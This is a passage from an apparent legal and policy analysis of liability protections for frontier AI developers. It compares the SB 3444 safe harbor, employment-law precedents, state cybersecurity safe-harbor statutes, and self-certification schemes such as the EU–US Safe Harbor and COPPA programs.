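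An affirmative defense can protect the developer almost as well as immunity. If the developer needs to prove only that it followed its framework, the one-hour tasks still defeat the claim. But the developer has to supply the proof, so missing test records count against it. The electricity company would also have a better chance of seeing the developer's internal documents, because a judge can often dismiss a claim barred by immunity before the two sides exchange evidence. Those documents might show that the developer skipped a test or ignored a warning, but they would not help the company argue that the framework was too weak unless the statute also set a standard for the framework.

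A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care still allows that argument. The electricity company could call experts on testing and show the court what other developers did. Formally, the presumption might change very little, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove that the defendant was careless. It would matter more if the statute required unusually strong evidence to overcome it, or if judges gave the framework more weight than the law requires.

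The weakest protection is a bar on punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. Courts generally reserve them for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness. The electricity company could still recover its full $1.5 billion by proving negligence, and would lose only the chance of an additional award. (Some state data-breach laws offer this protection or an affirmative defense, but for companies that follow outside standards.)

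The table applies these protections to the developer from the earlier economic example. The developer's 40% share of the harm includes only compensation. The presumption's effect is an assumption chosen to show what a moderate reduction would do.

| Protection for following its own framework | Share of harm the developer expects to pay | Level of precaution it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.2 |
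| Bar on punitive damages | 40% | 0.2 |
| Rebuttable presumption that defeats a quarter of otherwise successful claims | 30% | 0.15 |
| Affirmative defense that requires only adherence | 0% | 0.05 |
| Full immunity | 0% | 0.05 |

A developer could publish the same weak framework under any of these protections, but a presumption or a bar on punitive damages would leave it a financial reason to take more precautions than it had promised. An affirmative defense that requires only adherence to the framework removes that reason almost as completely as immunity does.

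### Harassment policies as a defense

American employment law has the closest precedent for a defense built on a company's own policy. In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, both decided in 1998, the US Supreme Court set out when an employer is liable for sexual harassment by a supervisor. Under *Faragher*, an employer is normally liable if a supervisor's harassment creates a hostile workplace. It can escape or reduce that liability by proving both that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the remedies it offered. The defense is unavailable if the harassment led to a dismissal, demotion or similar action.

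Employers usually rely on a written harassment policy with a complaint procedure, but the Court did not make a policy sufficient by itself. Two supervisors had harassed Beth Ann Faragher, a lifeguard for Boca Raton, and other women. The city adopted a harassment policy in 1986 but never distributed it to the beach staff. It also didn't monitor the supervisors, and the policy did not assure employees that they could complain to someone other than the harasser. The Court ruled that no one could find on these facts that the city had taken reasonable care. A developer held to the same test could not rely on a framework merely because it had published and followed it.

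The precedent fits AI accidents imperfectly. Faragher could have complained to the city, whereas the electricity company had no dealings with the developer before the accident. The Court created the defense for employers who would otherwise be liable for a supervisor's conduct even if they had been careful themselves. But a developer sued for ordinary negligence already wins if it can prove reasonable care, so a defense requiring the same proof would not protect it further.

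Such a defense would be more valuable if developers faced strict liability, which would make them pay for harm even when they were not at fault. In the same session as SB 3444, Illinois legislators considered H.B. 5044, which would treat chatbots as products and let courts hold their providers strictly liable for harm the chatbots cause. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, testified for the bill. If frontier developers faced a similar rule, a legislature could offer a defense to those that proved reasonable care, and victims would be no worse off than under negligence law.

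### When judges accept a policy without examining it

A requirement of reasonable care protects victims only if judges apply it. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined how judges treated employers' policies in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to defer to employers, meaning that they accepted a policy or procedure as evidence of nondiscrimination without seriously examining whether it worked. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout, or when the legal question concerned something they couldn't observe, such as an employer's motives.

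Two of these researchers later used the same data in a paper with another colleague, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015). The paper reports that trial judges deferred to at least one policy or procedure in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in over 35% by 1999. Appeals courts showed no deference before 1980, but deferred in almost 30% of opinions by the mid-1990s. These figures are probably low, because the researchers counted a judge who made even a minimal attempt to assess a policy as not deferring.

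Employees did worse when judges deferred to their employers' policies. After controlling for the type of case, the judge's politics and other factors, the researchers found that each additional policy or procedure a judge accepted without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. A policy that the judge had examined and found adequate cut them by about 70%, so an unexamined policy helped employers almost as much.

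Krieger and colleagues couldn't tell whether deference caused these losses, because a judge who had already decided against an employee might cite the employer's policy to justify the decision. They doubt that this explains the whole pattern, because it was stronger among liberal judges, who were generally more sympathetic to employees. It also held in cases where employers sought judgment without a trial, when judges are not supposed to draw inferences against the employee.

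Only the last eighteen months of the sample came after *Faragher*, so these figures are not a test of that defense. In one respect this makes them more worrying for AI safe harbors, because judges gave weight to policies that none of the discrimination statutes explicitly required. *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a New York case from 2000 that Krieger and colleagues describe, shows that a judge could accept a flawed policy even after the Supreme Court's warning. The employer's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who in Leopold's case was the alleged harasser, and did not promise to protect them from retaliation. The judge acknowledged flaws in the policy but ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do." Boca Raton had lost partly because its policy also gave employees no way to bypass a harassing supervisor.

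Judges might defer to AI safety frameworks for similar reasons. Few judges could assess a test for dangerous biological knowledge, and a long technical document from a well-known company looks responsible. But an electricity company with a $1.5 billion claim could pay for good lawyers and experts, which most employees suing over discrimination cannot do. Deference would probably be a greater danger in suits by individual victims, where it could turn a modest presumption into something close to immunity for the developer.

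### The dispute over recklessness

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that SB 3444's requirement of intent or recklessness was not a common standard for highly dangerous activities, where a company's intentions or fault usually make no difference. Courts often apply strict liability to blasting with explosives, for example, so a blasting company may have to pay for damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. Lior also expected plaintiffs to find it very hard to prove that a developer had caused harm intentionally.

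Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on state bills to increase AI developers' liability, objected that SB 3444 would give developers nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for accepting "a very weak requirement". He called this approach "pretty indefensible". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Transformer report in which Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time".

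Lior's comparison depends on whether courts would treat frontier AI like explosives, which they have not settled. But the criticism also holds when the comparison is with ordinary negligence. The electricity company would normally have to prove that a reasonable developer would have tested the model on longer tasks. Under SB 3444, it would have to prove that this developer knew of the danger. Developers' public warnings about catastrophic risk might help the company a little, but a developer can know that AI can be dangerous without knowing that a particular model can break into a power company.

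A recklessness threshold also works badly with a weak framework. A developer that tests thoroughly and records worrying results creates evidence that it knew of the danger, while one that runs easy tests may have nothing to disclose. A court might find a company reckless for avoiding tests so as not to learn of a danger, but the plaintiff would need evidence of that motive. If the company had promised only short tests from the beginning, it could cite its framework as an innocent explanation.

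### The case for limiting liability

The best case for limiting liability begins with uncertainty about what a court will require. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a judge can decide after an accident that an entire industry was careless, which is good for victims but makes it hard for companies to know how much care is enough. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that judges, like other people, have hindsight bias, so a danger may seem more obvious to them after it has caused a disaster. Kolstad and colleagues found that companies slightly unsure of the legal standard may take too much care. An AI developer might withhold a useful medical model because it would pay for a rare disaster but receive only a small part of the benefit to patients.

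A legislature could reduce these costs by directing courts to judge precautions by what the developer could have known at the time. Immunity for a self-written framework goes much further, because it protects developers from claims they would have lost even before a perfectly informed and fair-minded judge.

Damages from a single disaster could also bankrupt a developer, end services that millions of people use, and still leave most victims unpaid. Kierans and colleagues point to the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. The cap makes quick compensation more likely, though they note that it doesn't limit the harm itself. They suggest that a similar cap could encourage AI developers to adopt rigorous safety practices voluntarily, with a federal body certifying the developers that did.

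A cap on liability deals with ruin more directly than immunity does, because victims can still recover up to the limit. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a $5 billion cap would change nothing for the earlier developer with $5 billion in assets. A $2.5 billion cap would halve the expected payment and lower the developer's level of precaution from 0.2 to 0.1. That is a considerable loss of safety, but full immunity would lower precaution to 0.05. If the law also required developers to carry insurance up to the cap, victims might recover more than they could from a bankrupt company.

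### Exceptions for gross negligence and inadequate frameworks

A legislature could keep a safe harbor but deny it to grossly negligent developers. Definitions vary by state, but gross negligence usually means an extreme departure from ordinary care, and a plaintiff can often prove it without showing that the defendant knew of the danger. A developer's ignorance would therefore protect it much less than under a recklessness threshold. The electricity company could argue that using one-hour tasks was an extreme departure when other developers used tasks lasting several days.

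This exception would leave the worst developers liable but still leave ordinary carelessness protected. Its reach would also depend heavily on what other developers did. A court can find a whole industry negligent, as in *The T.J. Hooper*, but would hesitate to call a company's conduct an extreme departure if most of its competitors did the same. If the safe harbor led all developers to promise short tests, the electricity company would lose its best comparison, a competitor that promised longer ones.

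An exception for inadequate frameworks addresses the problem more directly. The statute could protect a developer only if its framework was reasonably designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and could require the developer to prove this. The electricity company could then challenge the choice of one-hour tasks even though the developer had followed its framework exactly. The developer that stopped on day nine might still lose its protection over a small breach, unless the statute also excused breaches that did not affect the outcome.

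The statute could discourage the deference that Krieger and colleagues found by requiring judges to explain why a framework was adequate before relying on it. Krieger and colleagues also cite evidence that agreements with specific goals and timetables, for which employers were held accountable, increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and networking programs had little effect. A judge could reasonably give more weight to a framework with measurable commitments than to one that promised "appropriate" tests.

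But this exception gives up much of the certainty that developers want from a safe harbor. A court would still decide after the disaster whether the framework had been good enough. A developer that could prove it had followed a reasonable framework would probably have won most negligence suits even without the safe harbor. To give developers a dependable answer before a disaster, someone other than the developer would have to set the standard or approve the framework.

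## Cybersecurity laws that tie protection to outside standards

Since 2018, Ohio has offered companies a defense against data-breach lawsuits if they write and follow a security program that matches a recognized cybersecurity standard. Several states have copied this design, and Colorado and Texas have borrowed it for AI. Because somebody else writes the standard, a company can't decide by itself whether its program is good enough. However, the best-known standards leave many of the important choices to the company.

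### Ohio's Data Protection Act

The law grew out of a 2012 breach at the insurer Nationwide that compromised millions of records. According to *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026), regulators investigated for five years, and the settlement talks never established what "reasonable security" required. Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, asked a group of private-sector experts which practices companies should follow and how the state could get companies to adopt them. The group concluded that trying to scare companies had not worked, and suggested giving them a financial reason to improve.

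The resulting law is the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, usually called the Data Protection Act. A company must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written program of administrative, technical and physical safeguards for personal information, and show that the program "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework.

The best-known frameworks on Ohio's list are NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. The list also includes two more detailed sets of NIST controls, the federal government's security rules for cloud services, and the Critical Security Controls of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit. A company can use any of these or combine them. A hospital or bank that has to follow federal security rules can use those instead. When a standards body revises a framework, the company has a year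 to comply with the new version.

Ohio's law allows a bakery to have a smaller cybersecurity program than a bank. A program's scale is appropriate if the company bases it on five factors: the company's size and complexity, the nature of its activities, the sensitivity of the information being protected, the cost and availability of security tools, and the company's resources.

A company that meets these conditions has an affirmative defense to any tort claim alleging that poor security led to the breach. (Torts are civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, and include negligence.) Customers can still sue for breach of contract. The attorney general can also take action, although Curtiss notes that the drafters had hoped to include relief from the attorney general's actions.

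Under a law like this, the electricity company in the earlier example could have argued that one-hour tests fell short of the outside standard, even though the developer had kept its promise to run them. In the earlier economic model, the same immunity lowered or raised precaution depending on who set the standard.

But Ohio's law discourages companies from promising more than they must, for the same reason SB 3444 does. A company has to comply with its own program as well as conform to the framework, and the law makes no explicit exception for small lapses.

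### How other states changed the design

Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (April 2026) lists nine states with cybersecurity safe harbors. Counts vary with the definition, and the Center for Internet Security's *Texas Becomes Fifth Safe Harbor State* counts only Ohio, Utah, Connecticut, Iowa and Texas. Since 2010, Nevada has protected companies that follow the payment card industry's security standard, though many lawyers call Ohio's later law the first safe harbor.

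| State | In force since | Who can qualify | What the company must do | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 2010 | Businesses and public bodies that handle personal data | Follow the card industry's standard if it takes cards; otherwise encrypt data that leaves its systems | No damages, unless grossly negligent or intentional |
| Ohio | 2018 | Businesses that hold personal data | Comply with a written program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework | Affirmative defense to tort claims |
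| Utah | 2021 | Any person or organization | Reasonably comply with a written program based on a listed framework or on its own "reasonable security program" | Affirmative defense to tort and other claims over security, response or notification |
| Connecticut | 2021 | Businesses that hold personal data | Comply with a conforming program | No punitive damages in tort suits, unless grossly negligent or willful |
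| Iowa | 2023 | Businesses that hold personal data | Comply with a conforming program that costs at least the company's probable loss from a breach | Affirmative defense to tort claims |
| Tennessee | 2024 | Private organizations | Nothing | No liability in class actions, unless grossly negligent or willful |
| Texas | 2025 | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Maintain a conforming program, scaled to size | No punitive damages |
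| Nebraska | 2025 | Private organizations | Nothing | No liability in class actions, unless grossly negligent or willful |
| Oklahoma | 2026 | Anyone who holds computerized personal data | Use "reasonable safeguards" and give notice of breaches | No civil penalties; affirmative defense in suits under the breach notice law |

Utah made two changes that matter for self-written frameworks. Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) notes that a company there can follow its own security framework if it is reasonable and meets certain requirements. Utah also requires only reasonable compliance with the written program. Curtiss objects to this, asking what purpose a written program serves if nobody follows it. The objection is fair for serious lapses, but the softer wording also makes a company that promises more than the framework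 requires less likely to lose the defense over one small lapse. Utah denies the defense to a company that actually knew of a threat and did not act on it within a reasonable time, if that threat led to the breach.

Connecticut's protection is much weaker because trial lawyers objected to an affirmative defense. Senator Joan Hartley, whose committee sponsored the law, recalled in Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick* that the lawyers thought such a defense "tipped the scales unfairly". Connecticut also gives companies only six months to adopt a revised framework. Curtiss doubts that companies will do this much work for such limited protection. She may be right, but the limited protection also reduces the damage if the standard turns out to be too easy to meet.

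Iowa tried to replace judgment with a formula. A company must spend at least as much on its cybersecurity program as the damage a breach could do multiplied by the probability of a breach. For a $50 million breach with a 10% probability, that is $5 million. Quinn Emanuel expects this requirement to make the defense much less useful, because so few companies would pay that much. But the company does the calculation itself, and if it puts the probability at 1%, it has to spend only $500,000. Curtiss warns that companies could take advantage of how little data there is on such risks. The test also counts money spent, so an expensive product would count in full even if it were useless.

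Tennessee and Nebraska bar class actions over data breaches unless the company was grossly negligent or willful, whether or not it had a security program. This removes much of a company's exposure, because few people would sue alone over one stolen record. Tennessee's separate privacy law, in force since July 2025, has a defense closer to Ohio's, for companies whose written privacy policy reasonably conforms to NIST's Privacy Framework.

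Texas's law, the Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025), sets different requirements by company size. Companies with fewer than 20 employees need simple measures such as password policies and training, and those with 20 to 99 need the Center for Internet Security's most basic tier of controls. Covered companies with 100 or more must conform to a framework from a list that ends with "other similar frameworks or standards of the cybersecurity industry". The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* calls the Texas version the weakest, mainly because it leaves out larger companies.

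Oklahoma's 2026 law covers almost everyone, but its standard is "reasonable safeguards", which is close to what a court would require in a negligence suit. The state's 2023 law covers only hospitals and is more specific. A hospital's program must reasonably conform to both of the main federal laws on health record security.

In 2024, the governors of Florida and West Virginia vetoed safe harbors that their legislatures had passed.

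### The federal rule for health records

Congress adopted a more modest version for health care in H.R. 7898, which became law on January 5, 2021, and covers organizations subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. According to Curtiss, an organization that has followed "recognized security practices" for at least a year can get lower fines and shorter audits from the Department of Health and Human Services. The law does not give it a defense against patients' lawsuits.

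The law therefore gives companies a reason to follow an outside standard without taking anything from victims. California could do something similar by reducing SB 53's fines for developers that met a demanding outside standard. The one-year condition makes it hard for a hospital to claim the benefit with a program it put together after an attack. That condition would suit AI less well, since a developer's safeguards for a new model may be only a few months old when something goes wrong.

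### A low target that still conforms

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is mostly a list of outcomes, such as managing users' credentials and monitoring networks for attacks. A company compares its performance on each outcome with a target it sets itself, taking into account how much risk it will accept. ISO 27001, the main standard in its family, also requires the company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and justify which controls it leaves out. Ray (2022) argues in *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security* that Ohio's reliance on such frameworks in effect defines reasonable security as a process. Ray sees this as a promising way to give companies specific but flexible guidance. It also means that each company writes much of the standard it must meet.

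Suppose an Ohio staffing agency keeps the Social Security numbers of 200,000 current and former workers. It adopts the NIST framework and writes a target for every outcome. Under these targets, administrators need a second proof of identity to log in, but everyone else needs only a password. The agency must install software updates every three months and read its security logs once a month. A consultant recommends stricter targets that would cost $600,000 more a year. The agency records that it can't afford them and accepts the remaining risk. It then meets every target it set.

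A thief buys a recruiter's stolen password and spends three weeks copying the records before anyone reads the logs. When the workers sue, the agency produces its written program, which has an entry for every outcome in the framework, and proof that it did everything it had promised.

The workers could reply that the program did not reasonably conform. Ohio requires a program designed to protect against "any anticipated threats", and stolen passwords are among the most familiar threats. The information was also sensitive, and requiring a second proof of identity costs little. The workers would probably have the better argument about passwords, but they would have more trouble with the logs, because round-the-clock monitoring is expensive and the law lets a company consider its resources.

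The agency would have found it much harder to set such low targets under a more specific standard. The basic tier of the Center for Internet Security's controls, for example, calls for operating-system updates at least monthly and a second proof of identity for remote access. But Ohio lets a company choose its framework, so a company that wants low targets has a reason to choose one that lets it set its own. In Texas, oddly, a company with 50 employees has to meet the basic tier, while one with 200 can choose the NIST framework.

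A program can also conform before the company has carried out all of it. Tony Sager, a senior vice president at the Center for Internet Security, told Government Technology that Ohio's law calls for "a planned program of improvement". His reason was that no company can adopt all of the Center's recommendations within six months. But a company that plans its own improvements can put the expensive ones last.

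Nobody has to approve the program in advance, and a company may not be able to find out reliably whether its program qualifies. Vorys' *Client Alert* warned that many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process, so a company might struggle to prove that it conforms. Ohio's law also doesn't define "reasonably". A company that has tried hard to comply may therefore learn only in court, after a breach, whether it succeeded. DeWine's group had set out to remove roughly this kind of uncertainty.

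### Whether the laws have improved security

There is very little evidence either way. In 2022, Sager said it was unclear how many companies were improving their security because of the laws. Senator Bob Hackett, who co-sponsored Ohio's law, told Government Technology that he knew of no case testing it. Curtiss wrote in 2026 that courts had still not tested the state laws.

Breach suits often end before a court considers how good the company's security was. In one Ohio case, attackers allegedly hit Associated Materials, a maker of vinyl windows, with ransomware in April 2023. *Ohio Federal Court Dismisses Data Breach Lawsuit* (Nelson, 2024) reports that a federal court dismissed the class action because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning that they had not shown the kind of injury that lets someone sue in federal court. The company therefore didn't need Ohio's defense. Other suits settle,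 and a defense might lower the price of a settlement without appearing in any ruling. Hackett suggested that the law might also discourage people from suing. This is plausible, but fewer lawsuits would not show that companies had become more careful.

Breach counts are weak evidence of whether these laws work. Reported breaches in the United States rose from 1,278 in 2019 to 3,158 in 2024, according to figures cited by Quinn Emanuel. But most states had no safe harbor during those years, and attackers were changing too, so the laws may have helped, hurt or done nothing.

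Nobody seems to have published a study comparing breaches or security spending in states with and without a safe harbor. The closest research is on state laws that require companies to tell people about breaches. Vaaler (2024) compared changes over time in states that did and did not adopt such laws, and found them ineffective. Inconsistent notification rules and poor distribution of the information to the public may explain the result. Safe harbors use a different incentive, so they could work better, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that a data security law has worked because it looks sensible.

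A similar study of safe harbors would be difficult. A company with customers in all fifty states can use Ohio's defense only against claims under Ohio law or in Ohio courts, so the defense may cover too little of its liability to change its spending on security. Researchers might do better to study companies that operate mainly in one state, such as regional hospitals, and to measure security practices, such as how quickly they install updates, as well as how often attackers succeed.

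Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer advocacy group, predicted in *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* that the law would encourage "a race-to-the-bottom approach" because companies would do what the safe harbor required instead of what they could and should do to protect people. That could happen if judges accept programs like the staffing agency's. If judges demand roughly what they would in a negligence case, companies have little incentive to weaken their programs, but they also gain little from the defense. No court has decided such a case, so it is not yet known which standard judges will apply.

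### AI laws that refer to NIST's AI framework

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 applied a version of this design to AI systems used for important decisions about people, such as who gets a job. It required companies using these systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), they could show reasonable care by maintaining a risk management program consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

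Colorado no longer offers this protection. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026, before the original duties took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights, and takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists the duty of care, the risk management program and the affirmative defenses among the provisions the legislature removed. No company ever relied on the original design in court, so its repeal is not evidence that it fails.

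Texas still has a reward of this kind. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain intentional abuses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage people to harm themselves. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's guidance for generative AI or another recognized framework. The attorney general enforces the law and victims can't sue under it, so the protection doesn't deprive victims of a claim under the law.

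NIST's AI framework leaves even more to the company than its cybersecurity framework does. It gives guidance on how to govern, map, measure and manage AI risks, but it does not prescribe how much risk is acceptable. A bank could follow it and set a sensible limit on biased lending, perhaps with help from existing discrimination law, while a frontier developer could follow it just as faithfully and decide that a small chance of helping someone build a biological weapon was tolerable.

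### Standards for catastrophic AI risk

No existing outside standard is specific enough to determine by itself whether a frontier developer deserves immunity, though some could help with parts of that decision. For example, protecting model weights from theft is largely a cybersecurity problem, so the more detailed NIST controls would be a reasonable starting point, but they would have to be strengthened against foreign governments.

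The European Code of Practice goes further on process by setting rules on independent evaluators. But it still has each developer define its own risk tiers and decide which are acceptable, much as the staffing agency did. OpenAI's legal framework leaves "acceptable" risk undefined, which shows how much discretion this approach can give developers.

Cybersecurity standards are more specific partly because the people who write them can learn from thousands of breaches a year. They know that attackers steal passwords and that requiring a second proof of identity often stops these attacks. AI developers have no comparable record of failures, and their methods change so quickly that Ohio's one-year grace period for adopting a revised standard would probably be too long.

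A standards body could begin by requiring the composite that Stelling and colleagues put together from developers' best existing commitments. Most companies would have to do much more than they do now, but at least one company would already have promised each thing required. The composite would work best for governance and much less well for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because even the best commitments on that question were weak.

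In the power station example, the developer needed to know how long its hacking tests should be, and NIST's AI framework doesn't specify a length. The European Code comes closest to specifying one because it calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, and the electricity company could argue that one-hour tasks no longer qualified. But the company could make almost the same argument in an ordinary negligence suit, so a safe harbor based on that wording would give the developer little of the certainty it wanted.

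## Data protection schemes that rely on self-certification and private approval

Under Ohio's law, nobody has to check a company's security program until someone sues over a breach. Several data protection schemes were supposed to hold companies to a standard before any lawsuit, through the companies' own declarations or private certifiers. Some ran for a decade or more, and outsiders have compared what companies promised with what they did.

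### Enforcing a company's own privacy policy

The simplest scheme has no certifier. Congress has regulated some kinds of personal data, such as health and bank records. For much of the rest, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promises in its privacy policy not to sell its customers' addresses and then sells them, the FTC can treat the broken promise as deception. California can similarly fine an AI developer for breaking the developer's own safety framework.

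Suppose two online shops sell their purchase records to the same advertising firm. One had promised never to share them, while the other had written that it "may share certain information with trusted partners". Only the first shop deceived its customers, but both shops' customers lost the same amount of privacy.

The FTC can still act against the second shop if its practices are unfair, meaning they cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practices' benefits don't outweigh. Unfairness is usually harder to prove than a broken promise. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a company is also responsible for an ambiguous statement if one of the ways reasonable consumers could understand it is false. A similar rule for safety frameworks would make ambiguity much less useful to developers.

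But most privacy policies never reach the FTC. Public Citizen's *What to do about privacy policies?* describes the work of Christopher Bradley of the University of Kentucky, who points out that consumers rarely read these policies. The people who interpret them are mostly decision makers inside the company who want to know whether a new project is allowed. A policy therefore constrains the company only if it is clear enough to rule out the project even when read in the company's favor, and a reference to "trusted partners" rules out very little.

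Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, developed a way to measure this vagueness. They defined vague and ambiguous terms, devised a score for comparing policies, and used language-processing software to apply it. They then compared policies written without privacy regulation with those covered by a federal financial privacy law or by the EU–US Safe Harbor, to see whether disclosure rules lead to clearer policies than the market alone.

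Researchers could score safety frameworks in a similar way, but they would have to measure strictness separately, because a clear policy can still be weak. For example, a shop's privacy policy could state clearly that the shop sells all its customer data to any buyer.

Some companies also overstate their compliance with privacy guidelines. Marotta-Wurgler (2016), in *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, examined whether companies advertised their privacy protections by citing outside guidelines. Only 27% of the 249 policies studied claimed to follow a specific guideline, and those policies generally didn't meet its requirements.

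The FTC generally can't impose a civil penalty the first time a company deceives its customers about privacy. Instead, it gets an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. In 2014, the FTC put the maximum at $16,000 per violation. These penalties can add up, but a company that falsely claims to follow a guideline may risk fairly little until somebody notices. Similarly, in the earlier economic example, a developer facing only a small fine did better by promising more than it delivered.

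### The EU–US Safe Harbor

From 2000 to 2015, American companies could receive personal data from Europe by joining a scheme called the Safe Harbor. EU law restricted transfers to countries that did not protect personal data adequately, and American law alone did not meet that test. The European Commission and the US Department of Commerce therefore agreed on seven principles, on subjects such as security, people's access to their own data, and complaints.

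A company joined by declaring to the Department that it followed the principles. It had to publish a privacy policy saying so, name an independent body to resolve complaints, and renew its declaration every year. It could join without an inspection. The governments set the principles, so a company couldn't choose an easier standard, as a developer could under SB 3444. But the company wrote its own privacy policy, and the FTC's power to enforce the scheme depended on what that policy promised.

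In *The US Safe Harbor*, a study for the Australian consulting firm Galexia, Connolly (2008) checked the whole membership list. He downloaded it on October 17, 2008, and applied a series of simple tests, removing the companies that failed each one.

| Test | Companies remaining |
|---|---|
| Entries on the list | 1,597 |
| Current members, without duplicates or irrelevant entries | 1,109 |
| Privacy policy not missing, and mentions the Safe Harbor | 925 |
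| Policy gives information about a body that resolves complaints | 646 |
| That body is affordable | 539 |
| Policy is open to the public, and claims about seals and memberships are accurate | 348 |

Only 54 of the 348 companies had extended their membership to every category of personal data. Many companies on the list had policies one to three sentences long. The shortest stated only that the company "maintains privacy measures that exceed Safe Harbor requirements."

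Two of Connolly's tests are debatable. He removed 107 companies because their chosen complaints body charged too much, and 151 because readers had to ask for the policy or enter a password, a restriction that might be reasonable if the policy covered only employees' records. But even without these tests, at most 606 of the 1,109 current members, or about 55%, could have passed. The affordability test also addressed a real problem. One common choice, the American Arbitration Association, charged at least $120 an hour for a minimum of four hours, plus a $950 fee, so a complaint would have cost at least $1,430. Companies either didn't disclose such costs or required the consumer to share them.

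Connolly tested compliance with only one of the seven principles, and he looked at what companies published, not at how they handled data. His results therefore don't show how well the 348 companies that passed, or those that failed, protected Europeans' data.

He also found 206 companies that falsely claimed on their websites to be members. More than half of these claims had been false for over a year. Private certifiers had accredited 36 of these companies as Safe Harbor members, although anyone could have checked the official list.

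Two earlier reviews for the EU, in 2002 and 2004, had found similar problems. Connolly found no sign that American authorities had acted on the false claims by late 2008. Galexia (2010) noted that the FTC later took action against six organizations that had falsely claimed membership. The FTC then took action against MySpace, Google and Facebook. Galexia told the European Parliament in 2013 that compliance and enforcement had improved somewhat, but that false claims and non-compliance remained high.

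The FTC could pursue a company for a false statement in its privacy policy, but Connolly quotes a warning that it probably had no power over a company that never published the required statement. A member without a policy was breaking the scheme's rules, but it had made no promise that the FTC could enforce.

### Why the EU's court struck the scheme down

The Safe Harbor ended for a different reason. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed how much access American intelligence agencies had to data held by technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, then complained to Ireland's data protection regulator that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which declared the Commission's approval of the Safe Harbor invalid in *Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015).

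The court objected mainly to government surveillance. American companies had to disregard the principles when these conflicted with national security or law enforcement requirements, and Europeans had no effective way to challenge the surveillance in court. A company could not have fixed either problem, even by following all seven principles perfectly.

The court said it did not need to examine the content of the principles, and it accepted that self-certification could be lawful if there were effective ways to detect and punish violations. Connolly's findings suggest that the Safe Harbor lacked these, but the court did not base its ruling on them, so the ruling is poor evidence that self-certification fails. The EU and the United States replaced the scheme with the Privacy Shield in 2016. The court struck that down over surveillance too, and the Data Privacy Framework replaced it in 2023.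 Companies joined both replacements by certifying themselves.

### Private programs for children's privacy

American law on children's privacy involves more outside review. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites and apps to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. An industry group can write guidelines for complying, and if the FTC approves them, a company that follows them counts as complying with most of the FTC's COPPA rule. Parents can't sue under COPPA, so this protection mainly affects what regulators can do.

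eCFR's *Safe harbor programs* requires a group's guidelines to give children "substantially the same or greater protections" as the rule itself. The group must compare its guidelines with the rule provision by provision. The FTC invites public comments and decides within 180 days whether to approve the guidelines. The group must also review each member's practices at least once a year, discipline members that don't comply, and get the FTC's approval before changing the guidelines. The FTC can revoke its approval if the guidelines or the group's enforcement of them don't meet the rule's requirements.

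The FTC could not approve a group's guidelines if they let game makers collect children's locations without asking their parents, no matter how carefully the group's members followed them. But the FTC can require equal protection only because a detailed federal rule already exists. In the earlier AI example, a regulator could have rejected the one-hour hacking tests on this ground only if a rule already required longer ones.

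Membership can also help a company with other regulators. Hasbro belonged to a COPPA program run by TRUSTe, which sells privacy certifications. In a New York case over tracking on children's websites, Hasbro paid no fine, while three other companies paid $835,000 in total, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Settles Probe Over Children's Privacy Certifications*.

### Whether certified apps were better

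In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018), Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues tested whether certified apps treated children's data better than other apps. They ran 5,855 popular free Android apps for children on modified phones that recorded what data each app collected and where it went. Software tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes. If random taps could make an app send a child's location, the app had not obtained a parent's verifiable consent.

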